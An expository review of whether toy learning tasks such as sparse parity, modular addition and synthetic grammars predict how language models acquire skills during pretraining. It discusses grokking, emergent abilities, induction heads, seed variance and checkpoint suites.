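# External validity of toy tasks as models of how language models acquire skills

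## The toy tasks, language model pretraining and five senses of transfer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The network acquires skills that nobody programmed, such as closing brackets, matching a verb to its subject, and adding two-digit numbers. A skill here means the ability to solve one defined class of predictions, measured on examples of that class. Watching a large language model acquire skills is difficult because a training run is expensive and nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict a large body of text. Many researchers therefore use toy tasks, which are artificial learning problems with a known solution, small enough for an experimenter to measure the whole course of learning.

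Small networks trained on toy tasks behave in regular and rather surprising ways. Performance may stay at chance for thousands of steps and then rise quickly, even though quantities inside the network change steadily throughout. When a network trains on a mixture of problems, it tends to learn the common ones first. Papers often present these results as a guide to language models. Whether they are a good guide is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. To answer it, we need to be fairly precise about what the toy tasks are and how language models are trained.

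### Four testbeds

In sparse parity, the input is a random string of n bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones at k hidden positions is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if the string is 0110100101 and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the bits at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. Two of them are ones, so the answer is 0. Flipping any one of these three bits changes the answer, but the other seven have no effect. The network receives strings with their answers and has to learn which positions determine the answer.

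The task is hard because knowing only some of the hidden positions doesn't help predict the answer. Over random strings, the parity of a wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the answer, even if the set contains two of the right three. A string of 50 bits has 19,600 possible sets of three. About twenty examples are nearly always enough to identify the right set, but finding it takes far more computation than that small number suggests. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In theory, with some noise, the minimum number of steps it needs grows as a power of the string length n, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden positions k. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a range of standard and less common networks on strings of up to 30 bits with two to four hidden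 positions. The networks solved these small instances within 100,000 steps, not far from the theoretical minimum, and most did so after a long plateau in which the error hardly changed.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, 50 + 100 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and their attention heads let the computation at one position in a sequence draw on earlier positions. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 3,800, and the rest were kept for testing. The network soon fitted the training sums perfectly but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a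 delay that researchers call grokking.

Multitask sparse parity combines many parity problems in one dataset. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) constructed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to illustrate their hypothesis that a language model's abilities consist of discrete units, or quanta. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is on, and this bit selects which positions in the task bits to use. Suppose there are three subtasks, the control bits are 010, and the task bits are 11001010. Control bit 2 is on, so subtask 2 applies. If subtask 2 uses positions 2 and 7, the relevant bits are 1 and 1, and the answer is 0. If control bit 1 were on instead, and subtask 1 used positions 1 and 4, the same task bits would give the answer 1.

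The experimenter also decides how often each subtask appears. Michaud and colleagues made the probability of subtask i proportional to i raised to the power −(α + 1), a Zipf distribution of the kind that word frequencies roughly follow. They used 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 25 times as often as the tenth most common and about 6,000 times as often as the least common.

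A synthetic grammar is a set of artificial rules that generates strings. Most of the grammars in this literature are context-free. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, such a grammar has production rules that expand hidden symbols into sequences of other symbols, hidden or visible, until only visible ones remain. The expansions form a tree with the string as its leaves, and giving each rule a probability turns the grammar into a probability distribution over strings. For example, if S expands to A B, A expands to either a b or b a c, and B expands to either c a or a c b, the grammar generates four strings: abca, abacb, bacca and bacacb. In these strings, the next letter is a after abc, b after abac, and either c or a after bac. A network therefore cannot predict what follows a c from that letter alone, and to predict well it has to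 take account of where the c sits in the tree.

Real testbeds are much larger. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses three levels of rules with eight symbols at each level, where every symbol can expand into pairs or triples. The triples alone yield more than 10^16 sentences, and the trees come in 1,872 shapes, so a model cannot memorize the language. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) had already found that GPT-style transformers learn context-free grammars with good accuracy, but it mostly examined networks that had finished training, whereas Parley studies them as they learn.

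### What the toys are good for

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for working with synthetic tasks: the experimenter controls the training data exactly, mathematicians already have algorithms for the problem, and anyone can check an answer. Because Parley's grammar is fully specified, one can calculate the loss (the average prediction error) of a network that uses only the last couple of letters, or only one level of the tree. The plateaus in the learning curves fall at those calculated losses, so we can interpret each plateau as a stage where the network uses only that information. Controlling the data also helps isolate the effect of frequency. In natural text, a common skill differs from a rare one in many other ways, whereas two subtasks of multitask parity differ only in how often they appear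 and which positions they use.

Then there is cost. To find out whether networks learn parity by lucky guessing, Barak and colleagues plotted how long learning took over a million separate training runs. Nobody could do this with language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their 32-billion-parameter model occupied 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. (A parameter is one adjustable number in the network.)

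Meng and colleagues also criticize toy studies because most train a model on a single task and so cannot show how tasks affect one another. They instead used a family of related problems about integers. They trained a small transformer on eight of these, then gave it twenty examples of a new one, finding the predecessor of a number. It reached 72% accuracy, but only 17% when they removed the successor task from the eight. Removing the task also changed the size of the mixture and the exposure to each remaining task, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

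### Pretraining and the public checkpoints

Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large text corpus, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token that had probability one half costs one bit and a token that had probability one in a thousand costs about ten. The average mixes very unequal things. When Michaud and colleagues computed the loss of several language models on about ten million individual tokens, values near zero were by far the most common, and tokens costing five to ten bits supplied most of the mean. A skill that matters for one token in a million could go from useless to perfect, saving ten bits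 each time, and lower the average by 0.00001 bits.

To see finer detail, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The suite they have used most is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI. It contains models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, an English corpus, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps of roughly two million tokens each. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. Researchers can therefore compare the smallest and largest models at step 5,000, for example, knowing that both were trained on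 identical text.

A training run also depends on its seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights or the order of the data. Biderman and colleagues did not repeat their runs because they thought doing so rigorously would be "ruinously expensive"; they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later reported repeated runs for small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The fifty runs had similar average accuracy, with two outliers among the largest models, and went through the phases of learning at similar times. They agreed less on individual questions. For most of training, the agreement between two seeds was about 0.5 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.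 Claims about when models of this size learn something on average are therefore better supported than claims about which particular items they get right. For parity networks, Barak and colleagues found that the time to a solution depends heavily on the starting weights and much less on the sampled data.

Pythia is now dated. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), points out that Pythia's largest model scores at about chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Ai2 also publishes the OLMo models, including Olmo 3, with all their checkpoints and data. It released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, to update Pythia's approach. Olmicro consists of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on eight GPUs. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent instead of standard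 attention, which may complicate comparisons with toy transformers.

A model suite can include many checkpoints but few from early in pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks how the output layer changes in pretraining, compared the public suites and found that Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. In the PolyPythias runs, models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. If a suite has no checkpoints in that range, any change there will look like a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, even if it was gradual.

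Checkpoints also let researchers intervene in training. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) takes the 160-million-parameter Pythia model at step 50,000 and resumes training on the original stream of text with an artificial taxonomy mixed in. It then does the same with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. This is an injection experiment, which places a controlled task of a kind once used only in toy settings inside real pretraining text.

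### Three things that can be wrong

Suppose someone reports that small networks learn a task in a certain way and concludes that language models do too. External validity concerns whether the finding about small networks supports the conclusion about language models. The report may have faults unrelated to that inference.

An experiment has internal validity if the supposed cause really produced the effect in that experiment. Meng and colleagues compared pretrained networks with randomly initialized ones on permutations after brief further training, but at first the two groups had different learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment). When they reran the comparison with equal rates, the benefit of pretraining was 11.7 percentage points at a low rate and only 3.0 at a higher one. The original comparison could not have separated the benefit of pretraining from the effect of the learning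 rate, however similar permutations were to English.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. It traces the idea to psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be verified directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) reviews several accounts, by psychologists and philosophers, of what would establish construct validity. On one account, scores should correlate with measures of other traits as a theory predicts. Another concentrates on the evidence and assumptions that lead from a score to its interpretation. The problem of establishing validity hardly arises in multitask parity, because the dataset defines each skill. For a language model, someone has to choose a test, a scoring rule and a threshold, and these choices can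 determine the finding.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from several model families on 91 short tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". They recorded when each task emerged and compared the order across models. When they defined emergence as passing a fixed accuracy, the orders agreed closely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. When they defined it as reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score, the consistency disappeared. The two definitions can differ greatly, since a model whose best score is 20% reaches half its best at 10%, when few people would say it has the skill. The finding that language models learn skills in a consistent order therefore depends on defining learning as passing a fixed accuracy.

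### Five senses of transfer

Even with a sound experiment and a good measure, "the toy finding holds in language models" can mean several things. A finding from multitask parity helps distinguish them. In that task, the network learns each subtask abruptly. The subtask's loss stays near chance level and then falls to almost zero, whether the experimenter trains for longer, enlarges the network or adds data.

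The finding transfers in *occurrence* if some skill in some language model does the same. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Pythia by tracking the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. For some tokens the loss drops at one particular size, so the finding transfers in occurrence with respect to model size.

It transfers in *prevalence* if such behaviour is typical. For most tokens, Michaud and colleagues saw improvement at several model sizes, so it does not transfer in this sense, at least at the level of tokens. With millions of tokens to search, a few sharp curves are easy to find, and they show only that the behaviour occurs. Even toy tasks do not always show it. On the ordinary parity task, two of Barak and colleagues' configurations, both wide networks with a polynomial activation function, had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start.

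Transfer in *mechanism* requires the same cause in both settings. Even if sudden drops were typical of language models, they could have a different cause, since toy tasks already show two causes for the same shape of curve. In sparse parity, gradient descent slowly strengthens the network's response to the hidden positions until the network can answer correctly. In modular addition, according to Nanda and colleagues, the network has already learned a general method before accuracy on new sums jumps, and the jump comes while weight decay (a constant pull of all weights toward zero) removes memorized answers. Language models might have a third cause. Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks mostly emerge after their components, so a composite task could become possible as soon as the model learns the last component.

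A finding transfers in *quantity* if the same numerical law holds, even if the constants differ. Michaud and colleagues set the exponent α to 0.4 in the parity experiment, while the loss of the Pythia models falls with size at an exponent of about 0.083. The law to check is the relation in their theory, where the exponent for model size equals the α that governs how frequencies fall off from one skill to the next. A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that a numerical law transfers. Barak and colleagues fitted a power law to the time that networks needed to learn parity, and the exponent got worse on longer strings, although neither the task nor the training method had changed. A law that can change between short strings and somewhat longer ones needs separate evidence before it is extended to pretraining.

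Last, a finding can transfer in *response to intervention*: a change that speeds up or prevents learning in the toy task does the same in the language model. In multitask parity, making a subtask more common causes the network to learn it earlier. A language model might also learn common skills earlier, even by the predicted amount. But in natural text, frequency is correlated with other properties. Common constructions are often short, and they share parts with other common constructions. The predicted relationship could therefore hold across skills at their natural frequencies and still fail when an experimenter triples the frequency of one skill and leaves the rest alone. Only an intervention like this would show whether it holds, and such experiments are feasible. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and 21% of some Pythia runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and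 measures of gender bias on a targeted test went down.

So each sense of transfer can hold while the next one fails. A later sense also does not reliably imply the earlier ones. An intervention borrowed from a toy task may work in a language model for reasons unrelated to the toy task, so its success is weak evidence of a common cause.

### How toy and target differ

Most doubts about transfer come down to a handful of differences between the two settings.

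| | Toy tasks | Language model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Either a small set many times over (about 3,800 sums, 40,000 passes, for Nanda and colleagues) or fresh examples at every step (Barak and colleagues) | Mostly one pass, with some repetition |
| Tasks | One, or a mixture with chosen frequencies | A mixture of unknown composition |
| Answers | Usually fixed by the input | Often several plausible continuations |
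| Solution | Known in advance | Unknown for most skills |
| Depth | Often one or two layers; up to twelve in the grammar experiments of Parley | 6 to 36 layers in Pythia |
| Weight decay | Sometimes strong (1 for Nanda and colleagues) | Usually a tenth of that or less |

Repetition and weight decay both matter for grokking, which is a gap in time between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. A network that never trains on the same example twice cannot show this gap. Pretraining nearly meets this condition. The standard Pythia models did not get through the whole Pile once, but those trained on the deduplicated version went through it about one and a half times, and Ettinger and colleagues note that their data mixes may repeat material. Weight decay in the modular addition experiment removes a thousandth of every weight at each step. A weight that the gradient does not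 maintain would halve about every 700 steps, or more than fifty times in the whole run. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or similar regularization. The largest Pythia model had a peak learning rate about an eighth of theirs, which further weakens the effect of weight decay.

The predecessor experiment suggests that the difference between one task and a mixture matters most for causes and interventions. In a mixture, learning one skill can help the network learn another, or the skills can compete for its capacity. Multitask parity mostly involves competition, because its subtasks use separately drawn sets of positions, so learning one helps with another only by chance.

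Noise changes what a plateau or a finished skill looks like. On a parity problem without noise, the loss can fall to zero, so any remaining loss reflects something still to learn. In text, even a perfect predictor would often be uncertain about the next token, and nobody knows how much of a model's remaining loss comes from this uncertainty. Synthetic grammars lie in between, because they may allow several continuations but their lowest attainable loss can be calculated. Noise also changes how hard parity is to learn. A computer can quickly solve the noiseless version as a system of linear equations, but complexity theorists believe that even slight noise makes every method slow. The networks of Barak and colleagues also learned from noisy labels, so their results probably don't depend on clean ones.

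Depth needs more systematic study. A one-layer network has to do everything in a single round of attention, while Parley's deeper networks divide the work between layers. Early layers handle neighbouring letters, and middle layers represent the upper parts of the tree. Parley notes that this resembles the organization other researchers have reported in large language models. The resemblance is suggestive, and it also means that results from one-layer networks might leave out a lot about how language models work.

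The lack of an exact solution may be the most serious difference, because it limits how well researchers can examine the others. They can compare a network's computation for modular addition with an exact formula, but most language model skills have no such formula, and tracing the computation still takes much manual work and judgment. Evidence about occurrence and prevalence is therefore much easier to get than evidence about mechanism.

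## Sudden learning after a plateau

Abrupt learning means a rapid improvement on a task after a plateau, within one training run. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues are a clear example, since their error stays near chance for thousands of steps and then falls sharply. Showing that language models learn this way is harder, partly because how rapid the improvement looks and how flat the plateau looks both depend on the measurement. A jump between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints may have been spread over two billion tokens of training. One metric can also stay flat while another, computed from the same network, is changing.

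In abrupt learning, the training loss itself falls suddenly, whereas in grokking only performance on unseen examples jumps. Abrupt learning does not require repeated data, so pretraining could show a lot of it and hardly any grokking.

### Jumps with size and jumps in the score

Much of the debate about sudden skills in language models concerns graphs that plot performance against model size instead of training time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the usual definition, from Wei and colleagues in 2022, that an emergent ability is absent from smaller models and appears suddenly once size or computing power passes some threshold. Each point on such a graph is a separate model at the end of its training, so the graph doesn't show how any of them learned. Suppose every model learns a skill gradually, but the small ones learn it so slowly that training ends before they have made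 much progress. A comparison across a few widely spaced sizes could then show a jump that didn't occur in any training run.

The scoring rule can also create a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let a model of size s have an underlying score that grows slowly with size,

z = a log s + b,

and let a benchmark count the task as solved only if z exceeds a threshold τ. Measured success goes from 0 to 1 at a single size, although z has no jump anywhere. The same thing happens within one run if training steps take the place of size.

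In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported emergent abilities come from scoring rules that give no partial credit. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed the metric. Quanta Magazine reported that on addition, the new metrics showed larger models getting more and more of the digits right, with no sudden change. Steady progress on digits can look like a long plateau followed by a steep climb when only complete answers count. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right independently with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. This rises to 17% at 0.7 per digit, 59% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.98.

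Nobody seriously disputes that the choice of metric accounts for some of the reported jumps, but researchers disagree about the rest. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that 8% of the benchmark datasets with the sharpest jumps stayed emergent by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet among the tasks that still show discontinuities under continuous metrics. It also argues that the statistic used to detect jumps is too strict, since four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, below the threshold for emergence.

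Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the objection on checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They plotted performance on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. The plateau remained on the two exams when they measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy. Difficulty with the multiple-choice format alone is unlikely to explain the plateau, because performance on a reading comprehension benchmark with a similar format improved from the start. Since the rise after the plateau was gradual, these curves are better evidence for a plateau than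 for a sudden end to it.

Continuous metrics can also mislead, because loss is the negative logarithm of probability. If the loss on a token falls steadily from ten bits to zero, the token's probability is still only 3% halfway through and 18% three quarters of the way through, so a plot of the probability looks like a plateau followed by a rise. A long stretch near zero is therefore poor evidence that nothing was improving. However, a steady fall in loss cannot create a large jump in probability between neighbouring checkpoints. If the fall took a hundred checkpoints, the probability would never rise by more than seven percentage points from one to the next, so a large rise within one interval is good evidence of a sudden change.

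### Induction heads and syntax

The best-known case of abrupt learning in language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If a passage contains A B C and later A B, an induction head lets the model predict C by looking back to what followed the first A B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how Olsson and colleagues tracked the formation of these heads in 2022. They measured how much a model gained from context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a passage from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the induction heads formed, while the overall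 loss curve showed only a small bump. Because the measure is a difference between two average losses, with no threshold, the objection that sudden jumps are artifacts of the metric hardly applies.

To test whether the formation of induction heads causes the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head received information about the preceding token directly, without help from an earlier layer. Removing the heads from a trained model would have shown only that the trained model uses them. With the changed architecture, one-layer models learned to use context in this way, which they otherwise never do, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is strong evidence that the formation of induction heads causes at least part of the improvement.

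Individual heads may still form gradually. Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments from 2024 in which many heads gradually acquired induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions largely added up, and the sharp transition appeared only in the total.

The other early case is BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of its attention heads began to follow syntactic relations during a sharp drop in the loss, and that accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterward. When the researchers suppressed this attention structure during training, the grammatical ability came later. This delay would be expected if the ability depends on the structure, although suppressing any useful kind of attention might slow learning. In both cases the network had to learn where to attend before it could perform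 the skill.

### Ten runs at each size

A single training run cannot show whether the timing of a jump depends on the skill or on chance in that run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the repeated Pythia runs, ten at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Each of their tasks is one prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. A skill counts as having emerged in a run if the correct token is the model's most likely prediction at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the midpoint between the first checkpoint where the correct token is the most likely prediction and the checkpoint before it.

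Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find this point. They tested a checkpoint from the middle of training, then one from the middle of the earlier or later half, depending on the result, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method is reliable only if a model that has got the answer right keeps getting it right. They report that they checked this and that it held.

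All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten at 410 million, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among the runs that learned, those of the same size did so at widely different times, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until that point, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, a pattern that the scoring method alone would not produce.

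Results were broadly similar on three other prompts. In the first, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, supplying "tion" after "atten". In the second, it had to continue a numbered list. In the third, a sentence about Mary and John, it had to name Mary as the recipient of something instead of repeating John. Models of around 124 million parameters often failed to learn the third task.

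Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the model during the jump, using the first checkpoint that answered correctly and the one just before it. For a prompt of N tokens, an attention head computes an N × N table S of attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on each earlier one. The head multiplies S by a matrix V, which holds the information available at each position, to produce the output SV. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint to get its table S′, then substituted S′ for S in the earlier checkpoint and left everything else unchanged, so the head's output became S′V.

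Baherwani and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose. They then patched up to 16 of the top heads at once. The probability rose more when they patched more heads, and this closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of these heads had changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token to be copied. The researchers conclude that learning these attention patterns is the bottleneck for the skill.

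Two features of the procedure make the result look somewhat cleaner than it is. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on one prompt and then used the same prompt to show that effect, so some increase was guaranteed. They also discarded heads whose attention had merely shifted toward the first token of the prompt, a common pattern in transformers with no clear relation to the task. Many of these heads had ranked near the top.

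Baherwani and colleagues repeated the analysis on different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, which partly checks the choice of heads. Two prompts shared on average about six of their top 16 heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. The overlap varied greatly between seeds, however, and in one run only two heads were shared. Copying also emerged at different times for different prompts in the same run. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point and when to copy at others.

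In multitask parity, every example of a subtask becomes solvable at about the same time, because the dataset defines the subtask by its rule. But if a language model learns to copy one string early and another much later, its average performance over many strings could rise smoothly even though its performance on each one jumps. So whether a skill counts as learned suddenly may depend on how finely we divide it.

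The experiment shows that some skills in some pretrained language models do arrive suddenly, on a continuous measure. It provides little evidence of how common this is, because Baherwani and colleagues picked the four prompts themselves, and two came from families where others had already reported sudden learning, namely repeated text and numbered lists. Estimating how common sudden learning is would require a sample of prompts that nobody had chosen for their interesting behaviour.

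### Supplying the attention pattern in a toy task

Nobody knows the one correct attention pattern for a piece of English, if there is one. To study how such patterns are learned, Baherwani and colleagues built a toy task where the pattern is known. The model reads 16 random bits and then has to predict 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three of the input bits, and these three stay the same throughout training. In matrix form,

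y = Ax mod 2,

where A is a 16 × 16 matrix of zeros and ones with exactly three ones in each row. If the fifth row has its ones in columns 2, 7 and 11, and those input bits are 1, 0 and 1, the fifth output bit is 0. The task amounts to sixteen sparse parity problems that share one input.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in steps, with long plateaus in the overall loss separated by sharp drops. Each drop happened because the network went from guessing one output bit to predicting it with certainty. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions for that bit. The order and timing in which the network learned the bits differed between seeds.

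They then directed the network's attention to the relevant bits by adding a constant to each head's attention scores for the positions marked in A, before the scores became weights. The plateaus disappeared, and the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits per row instead of three, an unaided network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a network with this help finished in under 1,000. Computing a parity is evidently easy for the network once it attends to the right bits, so the plateau is the time it takes to find them.

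Patterns of medium density were the hardest to learn, which fits this account because there are more of them. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose three. The network could learn every density with 8 input bits, but with 32 it learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps except the two trivial cases, where an output depends on one bit or on all of them.

A different toy task gave a similar result. In a cellular automaton, each cell in a row has a next value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Baherwani and colleagues used 256 possible rules, so the model also had to infer from the preceding rows which rule applied. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When they directed the model's attention to the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about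 100 steps at every row length.

The interventions in Pythia and in the toy tasks test different things, though they look similar. In the toy tasks, the correct attention pattern was present from the start of training, and the rest of the network learned around it. In Pythia, the researchers inserted the pattern into a model that had already trained to just before the jump. The result shows that the rest of the model was nearly ready by then, but not that attention was the only obstacle during the thousands of steps before. A closer match to the toy experiment would be to bias attention from early in pretraining and see whether the skill appears sooner, as induction did with Olsson and colleagues' architectural change.

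There are other reasons to be careful about mechanism. The toy patterns pick out fixed positions, or a fixed distance back, while copying and induction require a model to find the right position from the content of the text. Baherwani and colleagues warn that such patterns may behave differently. The effect of size is also inconsistent. More heads helped in both toys, which fits the idea that each head is another chance to find the pattern. But extra layers made the parity task harder, and networks of 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. In contrast, the larger Pythia models, which are mostly deeper as well as wider, learned their tasks sooner.

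### Two peaks across seeds

Zhao and colleagues studied how results vary between seeds. If a network either learns a skill or misses it, runs of the same size should fall into two groups, with few in between. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the accuracies formed two peaks, one low and one high, and as the networks grew further, most runs fell in the high peak.

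This could explain jumps across model sizes. Suppose a fifth of runs succeed at one size, half at the next and nine tenths at the one after. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see failure at first and success at the end, with a jump somewhere in between whose location depends partly on luck. The average over many runs would rise smoothly. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their data, depending on which seeds they plotted. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, while the proportion of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, at two heads per layer or at three layers, below which no network succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most did.

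Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two peaks by replacing it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The runs still formed two groups, so the choice of metric does not explain the peaks in this task. Schaeffer and colleagues may still be right that scaling is smooth when averaged over many runs.

For large language models, Zhao and colleagues could only approximate such an experiment. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored almost nothing. At 10%, their scores fell into two groups, and above 20%, every run scored about 25% or higher, where 25% is the score for random guessing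 among four options. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run at 10%. The loss on the exam questions also fell into two groups, but the distribution of the general training loss had a single peak.

These groups differ in a modest skill, answering in the multiple-choice format. Models in the low group failed to do this, and many in the high group used the right format but did not choose much better than chance. The models had also learned most of what they knew before the experiment began. The result is therefore good evidence that whether a pretrained network learns a format can depend on its starting weights, but only indirect evidence about skills learned during pretraining from scratch.

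Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences that fit two different rules for turning a statement into a question. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the superficial one relies on word order. With six layers, most of 80 runs followed the correct rule on new sentences, and some consistently followed the superficial one. With three layers, most runs scored around 70% and applied neither rule reliably. The peaks here represent two different rules rather than the presence or absence of a skill, and adding layers made runs more likely to follow one rule consistently, though not always the correct one.

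The Pythia results also show when skills appear during training. Baherwani and colleagues propose that success becomes more frequent with size because each run acquires a skill at a partly random moment and larger models tend to acquire it earlier, so more of them have it when training stops. On that view, jumps across sizes largely result from jumps during training. This is plausible for copying, where they observed both, but the four prompts are too few to establish a general rule.

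### Does a skill stay learned?

In some toy tasks, a model can learn a skill abruptly and later lose it. In parity the skill normally lasts, because there is no better solution once the network has found the right positions. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on problems of the form ax + by mod 29. The model had to infer the coefficients a and b from examples in its prompt, and was tested on pairs of coefficients that never occurred in training. A six-layer model trained on 256 pairs learned to solve problems with new pairs, then lost the ability as training continued. With 512 training pairs, the ability lasted. Models with two or four layers did not show this rise and fall.

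He et al. attribute the loss to competition inside the network between a general method and memorized solutions for particular pairs. The six-layer model had enough capacity for memorization to eventually displace the general method, unless there were too many pairs to memorize. Since the training tasks recurred constantly, this finding may apply only weakly to pretraining, where most text appears once.

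Language models sometimes get worse at individual predictions during training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters and tracked their loss on a million tokens of unseen text. Many tokens had sudden rises in loss as well as sudden falls. The rises tended to come at similar points in all five runs, even though the runs had different starting weights and data orders, so an unlucky batch cannot explain them. Some rises were temporary. Among 269 tokens that were heavily forgotten at some stage but well predicted at the end, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed.

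A model's loss on a token can rise without the model losing a skill. Early in training, the models predicted mostly from overall word frequency, then from pairs of words, then from longer sequences. A common word in an unusual place has a lower loss when the model relies on word frequency than when it relies on word pairs. Chang and colleagues therefore caution that what they call forgetting can accompany a better model of the language. Rare continuations were the most prone to this forgetting.

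Their result can be consistent with the random timing in Pythia. For a typical token, the learning curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. But tokens differ enormously, both in their final loss and in when they improve, so two curves can be close by that standard and still have their sharpest drops at rather different steps.

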